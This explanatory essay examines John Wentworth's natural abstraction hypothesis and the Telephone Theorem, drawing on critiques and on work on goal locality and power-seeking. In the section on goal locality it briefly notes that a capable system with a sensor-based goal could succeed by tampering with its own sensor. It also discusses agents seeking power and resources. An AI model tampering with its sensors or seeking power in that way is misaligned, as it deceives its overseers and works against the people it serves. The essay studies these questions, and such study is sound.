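# Do Far-Reaching Goals Depend Only on Redundantly Transmitted Information?

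## The disagreement and the concepts it turns on

An abstraction, or summary, is a description of a system that keeps some of the information about it and discards the rest. The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that small summaries can describe the physical world and that many different minds come to use the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed the hypothesis since 2020. Its critics favour goal-relativity, the view that the best summary depends on what the agent wants. Wentworth argues in reply that an agent whose goals concern distant things has only a narrow channel to them, and that this channel determines what is worth knowing, whatever the goal is.

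In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims: many kinds of agents converge on roughly the same summaries, these are mostly the summaries humans already use, and they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance. His mathematics concerns only the third claim. *Natural Abstraction*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate takes place, states the physical part of the hypothesis in terms of dimensions. The information relevant far away from a system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. For example, a water bottle contains a mole or more of particles (one mole is about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers give its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid.

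In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) describes the stock example, a gas whose molecules bounce around in a box. Every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the observer can predict nothing about the gas beyond what follows from its total energy (or, equivalently, its temperature), volume and number of molecules. Wentworth estimates that for billiard balls the uncertainty roughly doubles with each collision, and at that rate an error of one nanometre exceeds a metre after thirty collisions. On this account, the same limit applies to a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the physics of the gas determines which quantities remain useful for prediction.

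*No Abstraction Without a Goal*, a short 2022 essay, takes the opposite view. Summarising discards information, and someone needs a goal to decide which information is worth keeping. The comments below the essay discuss image compression, where a program can save three bits per pixel by rounding every colour value in a photograph to the nearest even number. Whoever wrote such a program evidently expected a human to look at the result. One commenter answers that more physical processes preserve the high-order bits, which the program keeps, so two photographs of the same thing are more likely to agree on those than on the low-order bits. Both remarks are consistent with the program, and the disagreement is over which one explains why the summary is good.

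*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues the critics' case by comparing whole minds. Mice presumably keep track of the vibrations a cat makes as it approaches from behind, and honeybees keep track of the dance that signals nectar 40 metres away. Humans do neither unless they set out to study mice or bees. The essay concludes that when two minds do share summaries, the cause is almost entirely similarities between the minds, including their goals. Wentworth agrees in a reply beneath the essay that it would count directly against his hypothesis if agents with different goals failed to converge, provided the goals reward fairly general abilities and the agents have those abilities.

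### The reply in four steps

Wentworth's plainest version of the argument from distance comes from the AXRP interview. An agent that wants to influence things far away will care about the summaries, he says, because "that's the only channel you have to interact with things far away". Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The agent's goal concerns things far away from the system it is looking at.
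2. The system can affect those things only through information that every stage along the way passes on faithfully.
3. So only that part of the system matters to the goal.
4. So agents with different far-reaching goals need the same summary of the system.

Suppose the gas is in a sealed, insulated tank, and one agent wants the tank's safety valve to hold tomorrow while another wants it to blow. Although their goals are opposite, both need to know the temperature, the number of molecules and the volume, which together determine the pressure. A thermometer anywhere in the tank will give them the temperature. Neither has any use for the position of one particular molecule at noon today, which no instrument could recover tomorrow.

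One of the two points in dispute is the premise that nothing affects a distant outcome except what the intermediate stages pass on faithfully (step 2). A billiard ball that starts a nanometre to one side will, after enough collisions, end up somewhere else, so in a plain sense the nanometre did affect the distant outcome. A defender of the premise has to mean only effects that an agent could predict or steer, and must then explain why the others do not count.

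The other is the move from "only this part of the system matters" to "everyone needs the same summary" (step 4). Daniel Filan, the interviewer, questions it with the example of a house that has two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rate of everyone inside. Both signals may arrive intact, but they go to different places, and an agent who cares about one distant receiver has no obvious need for the signal that reaches the other. Wentworth grants that different directions can yield different summaries, but adds that some versions of his theory don't use directions. In those versions, the episode of *The Simpsons* is a summary of the whole cone of air carrying the signal, much as rotation speed is a summary of a gear.

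### What the terms mean

In symbols, an abstraction is a function F that takes the detailed state X of a system to a smaller description F(X). Wentworth's *Public Static* (2020) gives everyday examples. A street map of New York omits potholes, water mains and the fronts of buildings, but a reader can still use it to answer questions about routes. "I'm going to play tennis" omits the racket, the court and the opponent, but a friend who hears it can still make some reliable predictions about the next hour.

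What makes such a summary a good one is harder to pin down. *Public Static* begins with a list of questions: a good summary keeps exactly what it takes to answer them. Wentworth then notices that this is too easy, since anyone can choose the questions to suit the map, and then any map of anything passes. His repair is to let distance choose the questions. F(X) must preserve everything that X reveals about variables far away:

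P(Y | X) = P(Y | F(X)) for every Y far from X.

Someone who knows only the summary should assign the same probabilities to distant events as someone who knows the full system. A believer in goal-relativity can stop at the earlier definition and say that the list of questions depends on the goal.

A summary that satisfies this equation for some target Y is a *sufficient statistic* for Y, meaning that it predicts Y as well as the full data does. Wentworth illustrates this in the interview with repeated measurement. If you weigh a parcel a thousand times on a scale whose errors follow a bell curve, the mean and standard deviation of the readings support the same estimate of the weight as all thousand readings. But they are not sufficient for other targets, such as whether the seventh reading was higher than the eighth.

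*Mutual information* measures how many bits an observer learns about one variable by seeing another. The formula is I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), where H(X) is the uncertainty about X before seeing Y and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty afterward. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a neighbour carries an umbrella on exactly those days. Seeing whether the neighbour has an umbrella then provides one bit about the rain. If the neighbour is wrong one day in ten, equally often in wet and dry weather, it provides about 0.53 bits, and if the neighbour decides by tossing a coin, it provides none. In the tank, thermometers at opposite ends have high mutual information, while the position of one molecule at noon has almost none with anything an observer could measure a minute later.

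Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, for someone who already knows the third, learning one of the two adds nothing about the other:

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z).

Two thermometers on a kitchen wall tend to agree, so a person who reads one learns something about the other. Once that person knows the true temperature, only each thermometer's small error remains unknown, and knowing one error doesn't help predict the other.

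A *Markov chain* is a sequence of variables, X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, in which each influences later ones only through the next, so X₀ and X₂ are conditionally independent given X₁. For example, a woman copies out her mother's recipe, and her daughter later copies that copy without seeing the original. If the first copy leaves out the amount of salt, the daughter can't recover it, however carefully she copies. The states of the gas at noon, one second later and two seconds later also form a Markov chain.

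*Distance*, in this debate, means the number of intermediate layers between two things. Wentworth models the world as a causal graph, a network with arrows from causes to effects, and pictures nested shells around the system (Markov blankets), such that any influence from inside a shell has to cross it to get out. Two things can therefore be far apart in this sense but physically close. *Public Static* gives the example of a computer adding 4 and 3, where the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit don't matter more than a few microns away, and only the numbers going in and out do. A rumour that has passed through twelve people in one office has also travelled further than a remark made over the telephone from Australia. The count depends on how finely one draws the layers. Filan objects in the interview that shells can sit close together or far apart, so nobody can say whether a thing is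 three units away or ten, and Wentworth agrees. His theorem describes what happens in the limit as the layers pile up, and doesn't provide a way to measure distance in particular cases.

The argument depends on distinguishing two senses of *redundancy*. Redundancy along a path means that the same information is present at every successive layer between two distant things. A sealed letter passing through five sorting offices is redundant in this sense. Each office in turn holds the full text, but it is only ever in one place at a time, so burning the letter would destroy it. Redundancy across places means that an observer can get the same information from many separate parts of a system. A headline printed in a hundred thousand copies of a newspaper is redundant in this second sense, and it would survive the burning of any one copy.

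Wentworth points out that the energy of the gas is redundant both over time and across space, since an observer can work it out from the state of the gas at many different moments and, roughly, from many different small chunks of the gas. The Telephone Theorem, his 2021 result about what information survives a long chain, deals with redundancy along a path. Redundancy across space is one of the requirements for natural latents, the variables that *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses to guarantee that one agent can translate its concepts into another's.

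### Goals near, far, fine and fragile

The argument from distance applies only to agents with *far-reaching goals*, which are goals whose success depends on variables many layers away from the agent's present choice. Keeping the tank's valve shut until tomorrow is an example, because an enormous number of collisions occur between the choice and the outcome.

A *local goal* concerns variables close to the agent or to the system it is summarising. Wentworth mentions something that optimises only a one-centimetre cube around itself, and sets it aside as uninteresting except insofar as it affects things further away. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives a fuller example, a game in which the player moves a cursor around a 6 × 6 grid and flips pixels between black and white. One player scores for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another, otherwise identical, scores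 for a white rim around a black 4 × 4 centre. The essay suggests that the first player would probably come to divide the grid into halves and the second into rim and centre. Every pixel is visible and at most a few moves away, so no long chain of layers separates the players from the pixels that determine their scores.

A *fine-grained goal* concerns a low-level detail. Someone might want one particular molecule to be in the left half of the tank at noon tomorrow. This goal is also far-reaching, because the molecule will go through a day of collisions before then. The labels can overlap because "fine-grained" describes what the goal is about, while "far-reaching" describes how much lies between the agent and the outcome.

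A *fragile goal* depends on information stored in so few places, or so delicately, that small disturbances destroy it. Someone has a fragile goal if they want to open a safe in another city and their only record of the combination is pencilled on a slip of paper. The safe is far away and its door is large, but whether it opens can depend on one smudged digit.

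## 2020: The first statement of the argument

Wentworth first made the argument about goals in a short essay dated 24 June 2020. LessWrong's *Abstraction* index lists about twenty of his other posts from that half-year. He was ending the project and writing down his current thinking, so the argument takes only a few paragraphs and has no proof.

The essay is about evolution, and what sorts of agents to expect in a world that small summaries describe well. Wentworth begins by observing that people can predict a dog's behaviour without tracking the molecules in its cells. He explains this by noise. Many unobserved variables surround any given variable X, and X can affect the rest of the world only through them. They blur everything about X except some summary f(X). So an agent whose goals don't explicitly involve things close to X will care only about controlling f(X).

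One of Wentworth's examples is again a computer chip. An agent with no interest in a transistor's exact voltage will care only about controlling whether it is on or off. His other example is a distant star, whose pull on other stars depends on its total mass, momentum and position but not on the churning of its plasma. He had already noted in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, from March 2020, that an astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat every other star as a point. This works because the difference between a lopsided star's pull and a point's shrinks much faster with distance than the main pull does, until disturbances that nobody measures swamp it.

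The definition of a good summary in the previous section concerned prediction, and an agent with goals also wants to act. The March essay therefore adds a condition for planning. If two settings of X have the same summary, then choosing either must have the same effect on distant variables Y:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y | do(X = x′)) whenever f(x) = f(x′).

Here "do" means that someone sets X to a value instead of observing it. Wentworth's example is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Any route through the San Francisco streets works if it reaches the right highway by noon, because the Los Angeles end of the trip is then the same.

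The conclusion about goals takes one more line. Suppose an agent's success u depends only on the distant variables. What it can expect from setting X to x is

E[u(Y) | do(X = x)] = Σ u(y) · P(y | do(X = x)),

summed over all possible outcomes y. By the planning condition, this sum is the same for x and x′. Since u could be any function of Y, every agent with a goal of this kind is indifferent between two settings that share a summary.

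This sets an upper limit on what such an agent needs to know. Alex Turner, then an alignment researcher at Oregon State University, made the point in a discussion beneath his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (2019). He would add "if it cares at all" to Wentworth's conclusion, because an agent that is equally happy with every outcome has no use for f(X) either. Agents that do have preferences may need only part of it. A sailor steering by a star, for example, needs its position but not its mass. So the 2020 argument implies that no distant goal requires more than f(X), which is a weaker claim than that all distant goals require the same information.

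### Which goals the condition leaves out

The argument applies only to goals that "do not explicitly involve things close to" X, and Wentworth also sets aside goals about the low-level details of X itself. So it doesn't cover the goals of an engineer checking voltages to find a faulty transistor, or of a physicist studying the plasma in a star to understand convection. The pixel-flipping game in *Abstractions are not Natural* doesn't refute this version of the argument, because every pixel in the game is a few moves away. But the game does raise the question of how many of real agents' goals are local.

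Around the same time, Adam Shimi proposed in *Locality of goals* (2020) to classify goals by how far from a system someone would have to look to check whether it had achieved them. If the goal is for the system's own sensor to show the number 23, checking the sensor is enough. If the goal is to keep the room at 23 °C, one has to check the room, and if it is a world without deaths from cancer, one has to check the whole world.

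Shimi combines this with a division suggested by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, according to which part of the picture a goal concerns:

- the *input*, such as a sensor reading;
- the *output*, as with a robot that only twitches;
- the *internals*, as with a depressed person whose one aim is to feel good;
- the *environment*, which covers most human goals.

A simple thermostat has an input goal. Shimi takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the same mechanism, wired to other instruments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Nothing inside it is specific to heat. If engineers added a camera, a location signal and some general reasoning, it would suit fewer and fewer settings other than a heated room, and it would make more sense to say its goal is about the room. The difference matters for safety because a capable system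 with an input goal could succeed by tampering with its own sensor, while one with an environmental goal would have reason to seek resources in the world.

In a comment on Shimi's essay, Wentworth restates his argument and notes that the two of them measure different distances. Shimi measures from the agent to the things it cares about, while Wentworth measures from the system X to those things. The two measures give different results for an astronomer who wants to know the pattern of spots on a star a hundred light years away. The goal is far from the astronomer but right next to the star, so a summary of the star's mass and position isn't enough. A thermostat's goal is local, and therefore far from the star, so the thermostat needs no details about the star. On Wentworth's measure, then, even agents with local goals can rely on summaries of nearly everything except the systems close to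 their goals, which are also the systems they have most reason to think about.

Shimi tentatively defines locality as the inverse of the radius of the smallest ball around the system that contains everything needed to check the goal. One reader objects that keeping a room warm stops being local if somebody moves the room across a continent, and that caring about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as caring about the entire galaxy. A better measure of size might solve the vase problem. A more basic difficulty is that behaviour alone can't reveal which kind of goal an agent has. If an agent that wants the room to be warm instead had the goal of maximising the probability that the room is warm, given everything it has sensed and done, it would act exactly as before, even though the new goal is a function of only its inputs and outputs.

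### Resources and power

If different agents care about f(X) but not the rest of X, they will compete to control the same things. Wentworth connects this to *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some actions are useful for a wide range of goals. For example, someone who has to get quickly to a random point on Earth will probably start by driving to the nearest airport.

Wentworth illustrates the argument with StarCraft, a strategy game in which players gather resources and spend them on buildings and armies. The map is finite, so over a long game a player can march units anywhere, and can also tear down buildings and put them up elsewhere at a cost. What the player can do much later therefore depends little on the present positions of units and buildings but heavily on the stock of resources. He suggests that this is partly how people decide what to call a resource.

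A reader answered that low-level details can matter as a means to an end. For example, an army on the wrong side of a river may lose a battle and the mine it was guarding. Wentworth replied that the details then matter only through their effect on f(X), so the agent is still indifferent between any two positions that lead to the same resources. This is consistent, but it makes the summary larger than the example suggests. Just before a decisive battle, predicting the next hour's resources takes a good deal of information about where the units are. Positions stop affecting later resources only if the players have time to undo them.

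Wentworth also proposed a link to Turner's mathematical work on power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, model the world as a set of states between which an agent moves by choosing actions. A goal assigns a reward to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. They define the POWER of a state s as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over randomly drawn goals:

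POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · (V*(s, γ) − E[D]).

V* is the average total reward under the best strategy for each goal. E[D] is the average reward of a single state. The formula subtracts E[D] because the agent can't change its current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Turner's post gives a small example. An agent can eat candy now or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose between eating chocolate and hugging a friend. Whichever of the three it chooses lasts forever. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent counts only the next step, candy and waiting are equally likely to be the better choice. If it cares mostly about the distant future, waiting is best for two-thirds of goals, because two of the three final outcomes require it.

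In Wentworth's proposal, X is the current state and f(X) describes which options remain open in the far future. POWER would then increase with f(X). Turner and colleagues' results fit this fairly well. They prove that instrumental convergence doesn't exist when γ is 0, which matches Wentworth's exemption for goals about what is near. They also prove that, as γ approaches 1, a state A that can lead to a state B has strictly more POWER than B exactly when A also gives access to additional loops of states in which the agent could remain. But Wentworth also assumed that agents would seek out the states with the most options, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which a different move is better for most goals.

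The link remained a proposal. In a later review of Turner's post, Wentworth objected that the model treats the whole world as one undivided state, which makes it hard to express that two agents want the same resource or that one thing is far from another. He preferred a network of separate variables, and Turner agreed with the criticism. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, the version published in 2021, derives the tendency from symmetries of the environment. In 2023 Turner added a note to the post saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that it was "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

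In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to inferring what agents will pursue from what would be useful to them. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a good objection to the claim that agents will compete for f(X), but a weaker one to the claim about summaries, since a person who would never rob a bank still keeps track of money. *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, a later essay, uses the corollary to argue that if most people's plans depend on the same few intermediate goals, an AI that avoids interfering with those goals will mostly stay out of everyone's way.

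### A world like a hash function

This would not work in every possible universe. Wentworth imagines one that behaves like a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file into a short string of characters so that changing one letter of the file scrambles the whole string. There, most bits would depend on most other bits, and predicting anything would take near-perfect knowledge of everything.

His April 2020 essay *Noise Simplifies* contains a toy version. Someone has a long list of random whole numbers from 1 to 10 and wants to know whether their sum is odd or even. They can easily work this out from the full list, but if one number is missing, the others provide no information about the answer. An agent in the hash universe would be in the same position. If it knew everything, every detail of X would matter to its distant goals, but if it had even a small gap in its knowledge, nothing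 it knew about X would help. Either way, agents with different goals would have no short list of variables to share.

A reader of that essay suspected the example was rigged. If each number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, the odds are five to one that a single missing number is even, so the rest of the list is still worth adding up. Wentworth agreed, but replied that this advantage soon disappears as more numbers go missing. With five missing, the chance that they add up to an even number is about 57 per cent, and with ten it is about 51 per cent.

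The real world clearly doesn't behave like a hash function everywhere, since people can predict things like a dog's behavior. But the argument about goals also requires f(X) to be small. No definition can guarantee this, because the complete description f(X) = X satisfies every equation above. In June 2020, the claim that most information about X gets lost on the way rested mainly on everyday experience.

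Wentworth did have a related inequality. *Integrating Hidden Variables Improves Approximation*, also from April 2020, compares the true probabilities P for some observed variables X with those of a simplified model Q, when there is also a hidden variable Y:

D(P[X] ‖ Q[X]) ≤ E[D(P[X | Y] ‖ Q[X | Y])].

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the truth, and E averages over the values of Y. The left side is the model's error for someone who ignores Y, and the right side is its average error for someone who knows Y. So ignoring hidden variables never makes a simple model worse on average. But the improvement from ignoring them could be zero, and Wentworth points out that the inequality doesn't establish its size.

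He also ran a quick simulation that month of 1,000 randomly connected, normally distributed variables. A single shared factor accounted for about 98.9 per cent of the correlation among 100 of them picked at random. One factor is an extremely short summary, but variables of this kind combine by simple addition, so the simulated system could never have behaved like a hash function.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth's list of claims to be tested still included the claim that most physical systems have small summaries. His example was a sled, whose speed an experimenter can keep consistent by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions. Later that year, in *The Telephone Theorem*, he proved a result about how information disappears over long distances.

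## 2021: Why only faithfully copied information travels far

In the children's game of Telephone, players stand in a line and each whispers to the next what they think they heard. A player who can't tell whether a word was "dish" or "fish" has still learned a lot about it. But by the end of a long line, often only the original sentence's rough length remains. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth treats the whole physical world as a game of this kind. If someone tries to judge a toaster's temperature from across the kitchen, the players correspond to the layers of air in between. For a gas in a box, the players correspond to the states of all its molecules at successive moments.

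The June 2020 argument relied on the assumption that noise blurs everything about a system except some summary. The theorem describes what survives the noise, at least in the limit of an infinitely long line of players. As Wentworth explains in the AXRP interview, it applies to worlds in which things directly affect only their neighbours. Our world is one of them because nothing travels faster than light.

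### The proof

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, M₃, … the layers it passes through. They form a Markov chain, and the proof tracks the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ) between layer n and the original.

1. The information never increases from one layer to the next. Everything in Mₙ₊₁ that bears on M₀ came through Mₙ, so someone who knows Mₙ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ₊₁. It follows that

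   I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

   The right side is what Mₙ would add for someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁, and it can't be negative.

2. The information can't fall below zero. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach a limit, as long as it was finite to begin with.

3. So the losses must dwindle. All the later losses together can't exceed the amount in the first layer. If M₁ holds one bit about M₀, at most 100 steps can lose a hundredth of a bit or more.

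4. Suppose a step loses nothing at all. Then Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ justify exactly the same beliefs about the original. Write fₙ(Mₙ) for the probabilities P(M₀ | Mₙ) that someone should assign to the possible originals after seeing layer n. For every pair of values that can occur together,

   fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

5. fₙ(Mₙ) is a sufficient statistic for M₀, because it is itself the best prediction that the layer allows.

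Wentworth calls the equation in step 4 a *deterministic constraint* because it holds every time, not just on average. Information can pass from one layer to the next without loss only if such a constraint carries it. Conversely, if two layers always agree on some quantity, and that quantity contains all the information either layer has about M₀, then the step between them loses no information about M₀.

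In most real chains the losses shrink without ever reaching zero, and Wentworth's proof didn't cover this case in detail. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long review of his research by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, does. The loss at each step equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs, E[D(fₙ(Mₙ) ‖ fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁))], so the beliefs draw together as the losses approach zero. Chan, Lang and Jenner prove that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability, which means that the chance that it differs noticeably from its limit goes to zero.

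The function f can change from layer to layer. Suppose the air next to the toaster is always 40 degrees cooler than the toaster, and the air across the counter is always 100 degrees cooler. Then f₁ adds 40 to a thermometer reading, f₂ adds 100, and both give the toaster's temperature. Predictable changes lose no information because anyone who knows about them can correct for them, whereas draughts do lose information because nobody knows how much to correct for them.

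The values of f can also be relabeled freely, as long as different values keep different labels. This allows familiar physical quantities to stand in for a list of probabilities. For example, if a box of gas has been standing for a day, someone who could examine every molecule now could conclude only that yesterday's gas had a certain energy, number of molecules and volume. Every arrangement of molecules that fits those three numbers remains as likely, relative to the others, as it was before the examination. The three numbers therefore identify the whole list of probabilities and can be used as its label. Wentworth adds that if physicists found another quantity that the collisions preserve, it would have to be included with these three.

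### Copying a bit and cutting string

Suppose the message is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each player passes on the wrong value with probability 0.01. Two errors cancel out, so after n steps the bit matches the original with probability

qₙ = ½(1 + 0.98ⁿ).

After 100 steps, q is about 0.566, only slightly better than a coin toss. The remaining information is 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q), or about 0.013 bits.

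Now let the players pass along three copies of the bit. Each copy still flips with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the others, but every player takes a majority vote and resets all three copies to the winner. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies flip at once, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298.

After 100 steps, the bit is correct with probability 0.971, and about 0.81 bits of information remain, more than sixty times as much as without tripling the storage.

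| Steps | Bits left, one copy | Bits left, three copies with a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | effectively 0 | 0.000005 |

In the limit, both lines of players lose all the information. A player far enough along should think 0 and 1 equally likely whatever they hear, so fₙ(Mₙ) settles at one half. This satisfies the equation in step 4, but a quantity that always equals one half carries no information. The theorem therefore gives the same result for both columns of the table, although at 100 steps a person would much prefer the three copies.

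Information can survive forever if the number of copies keeps growing. Wentworth's example starts with a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away, then cuts two pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut misses by a random amount that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. After ten rounds there are 1,024 strings, and a typical one differs from the original by about 3.2σ. Their average is more accurate. Round k adds 2ᵏ independent errors, and averaging them divides their variance by 2ᵏ, so after n rounds the variance of the average is

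σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ).

However many rounds there are, the average is at least as accurate as a single direct measurement of the original with error σ. In a chain of single strings, the error reaches 10σ after 100 rounds and keeps growing without limit. If the original length had a standard deviation of 10σ, the growing family of strings would retain about 3.3 bits of information about it indefinitely, while the single chain would retain only half a bit after 100 rounds.

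No string in this example is an exact copy, and the average of one round almost never equals the average of the next. But the gap shrinks, to about 0.02σ between the tenth and eleventh rounds. The constraints have to become exact only in the limit, which Wentworth calls "the big loophole". He suspects that such constraints always involve an average over many independent errors, but he leaves the question open.

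### A book on a laser beam

In both examples, extra copies held side by side preserve the message, but information can also travel far without them. Chan, Lang and Jenner attribute to Wentworth the claim that any faithfully transmitted information is redundant, "since it is contained in every layer". This is true of redundancy along a path, but it doesn't imply redundancy across places.

Suppose someone sends a book of a million characters to the Moon by laser. At eight bits per character and ten billion bits per second, the transmission lasts 0.8 milliseconds and forms a streak of light 240 kilometres long in flight. If the optics are good, every point along the route receives the full text in turn. But the beam contains only one copy of each sentence at a time. Blocking the beam for 80 billionths of a second would delete a hundred characters, and nobody could restore them from the rest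 of the light. A person a kilometre to one side of the beam would receive nothing.

The theorem applies to both the book and the gas. Each layer of space along the beam passes the text to the next, and f keeps all eight million bits. But the text differs from a temperature because observers all over the tank can measure a temperature for themselves. An agent who wants someone on the Moon to enjoy the book may care about every word, while an agent with plans for the field next door doesn't need the text.

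Filan raised this difficulty about directions with the example of a house with two antennas, and the theorem makes it more precise. To apply the theorem, one must first choose the layers, which can run along either beam or out through the garden. An agent would naturally choose the chain that leads to the thing it cares about. The theorem then supports well the premise that the agent can rely only on what gets through (step 2 of the reply), but it does not support the conclusion that agents with different distant goals need the same summary (step 4), because their goals may lie at the ends of different chains.

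At the time of the AXRP interview, Wentworth's mathematics didn't yet explicitly deal with agents. He had only recently begun to think of them as things that optimise at a distance.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Before he worked on the review, Lang posted an "uncharitable summary" in the comments on *The Telephone Theorem*, reducing the theorem to two statements. The first, which he considered a tautology, is that remembering P(M₀ | Mₙ) is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ. The second is that nobody can go on losing information forever, so the predictions eventually settle down. He found the proof itself non-trivial. He thought Wentworth really wanted a way to replace the list of probabilities with something like a temperature, a volume or the length of a message, but Lang had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

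The complaint is fair when applied to f. In the gas, physicists already knew about energy, and the theorem explains why it belongs in the summary. For a system nobody understands yet, the answer "the probabilities you should assign to the starting states" is correct but doesn't help anyone find the right variables.

Wentworth wanted a program that could compute the abstractions in a simulated system, and he valued the theorem partly because he hoped it would make them easier to find. The direct method is to tabulate how one part of the system depends on a distant part, but these tables grow impossibly large. If a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch can be in ten states, a full table has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Looking for quantities that match from layer to layer only requires solving equations, which is hard but much more manageable. This is a good reason to care about the theorem,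 but it concerns computation and has little to do with goals.

Lang's other complaint matters more for goals. In the theorem, the observer moves further and further from M₀ but always has to predict M₀, like an astronomer inferring something about a star from light that has crossed many layers of space. An agent with a far-reaching goal is in the opposite position, examining a nearby system to learn how it will affect things far away. Wentworth concluded from the theorem that most human abstractions summarise information relevant at a distance. Lang replies that the mathematics varies only the sender of the information, and that a conclusion about nearby objects would require varying the receiver.

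Mutual information is symmetric, so the number of bits is the same whichever way one looks. The summaries are different, though. The agent needs a function of the nearby system,

gₙ(M₀) = P(Mₙ | M₀),

which gives the odds of each distant outcome for each state the system could be in. Along a single chain, this function behaves fairly well. If two starting states lead to the same odds at layer n, they also lead to the same odds at every later layer. An agent whose goal lies further along the chain therefore never has to distinguish more starting states than one whose goal lies nearer.

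But it may never be able to distinguish fewer. In the example with one copy of a bit, the chance of a 1 after 100 steps is 56.6 per cent if the bit started as 1 and 43.4 per cent if it started as 0. The two chances get closer with every step but never become equal. Strictly speaking, the agent's summary therefore has to include the whole bit at every finite distance, even when almost none of the information gets through. To justify leaving the bit out, one has to decide what difference is too small to matter, and this depends on the stakes. A gambler who would win a million dollars by guessing the hundredth player's bit should be willing to pay up to about $66,000 to learn the first player's.

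With many distant targets, even an approximate summary may have to be large. Suppose a library sends each of its books along a separate laser beam to a different star. The chain to each star discards all the books but one, so someone who cares about only one star can forget the rest, but someone who cares about all the stars can't forget any. Lang has this situation in mind when he says it's unclear whether anyone can throw away information about nearby things when predicting arbitrary distant things.

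### How far is far enough?

The theorem describes what happens after infinitely many layers, but people's goals are a finite distance away. Chan, Lang and Jenner argue that most of the abstractions people care about belong to finite distances. Their example is a rotating gear. Its speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would drown out any effect before it reached another galaxy. The same is true of time, since the gear's speed will certainly make no difference at the heat death of the universe. Taken literally, a rule that keeps only what survives forever would discard the gear's rotation along with the jiggling of its atoms.

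Their illustration of why abstractions might be natural also depends on short distances. A mouse running from a cat doesn't need to track each of the cat's hairs, because the hairs' movements soon stop having any effect the mouse could predict. It does need to know the cat's position and direction, but that information only has to stay useful for the next few seconds. Nobody could use it to predict anything about the same garden a century later.

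The proof does limit losses over finite distances, because the total loss can't exceed the information in the first layer. This limit is informative if the first layer holds one bit. But if it holds 10²⁴ bits, the limit allows a whole bit to be lost at every step for 10²⁴ steps. An agent whose goal lies a thousand layers away therefore couldn't use the theorem to work out which facts will survive that far.

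The table of bit copies suggests a better answer. Suppose a system contains two bits, one stored in a single copy and the other in three copies with a vote. After ten steps, an observer would still get something useful from either. After 100 steps, about 0.82 bits of information remain in total, and more than 98 per cent of that is about the bit with three copies. For goals at around that distance, a summary that keeps only that bit is excellent. After 10,000 steps, neither bit is worth remembering.

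So a finite version of the argument works when some facts fade much more slowly than others. A gear seems to fit, because the vibrations of its atoms become unpredictable within a tiny fraction of a second, while its rotation can stay steady for hours. Between those two times, the useful information hardly changes, and agents with many different goals on this plateau could use the same summary. If a system's facts instead fade at every rate from very fast to very slow, there is no plateau, and the best summary changes gradually with distance. Chan, Lang and Jenner leave open which picture is more common, asking whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or whether one can move smoothly between them.

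Even in the favourable case, physics determines only which facts survive to a given distance, and which distance matters depends on the goal. Someone in the same workshop needs to know how fast the gear is turning, but someone planning for the next millennium doesn't.

In his reply to the review, Wentworth said he totally agreed with this criticism and that finite distances had been a major focus of his work for the previous couple of months. He said the problem was also one reason he hadn't made his proofs more formal, because he expected the right version to involve finite approximations and didn't yet know how to handle them. Later in the exchange, he admitted that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

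### Nothing in the theorem makes the summary small

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds only if the surviving information is much smaller than the system it came from. Wentworth had claimed this was true of most physical systems, and after finding the theorem he wrote, "I think this claim is now basically proven". He added that some work remained, including on the "dimension" of the summary, roughly how many numbers it takes to write it down. Chan, Lang and Jenner respond that the claim is about the size of the summary, so that size can't be a detail to fill in later.

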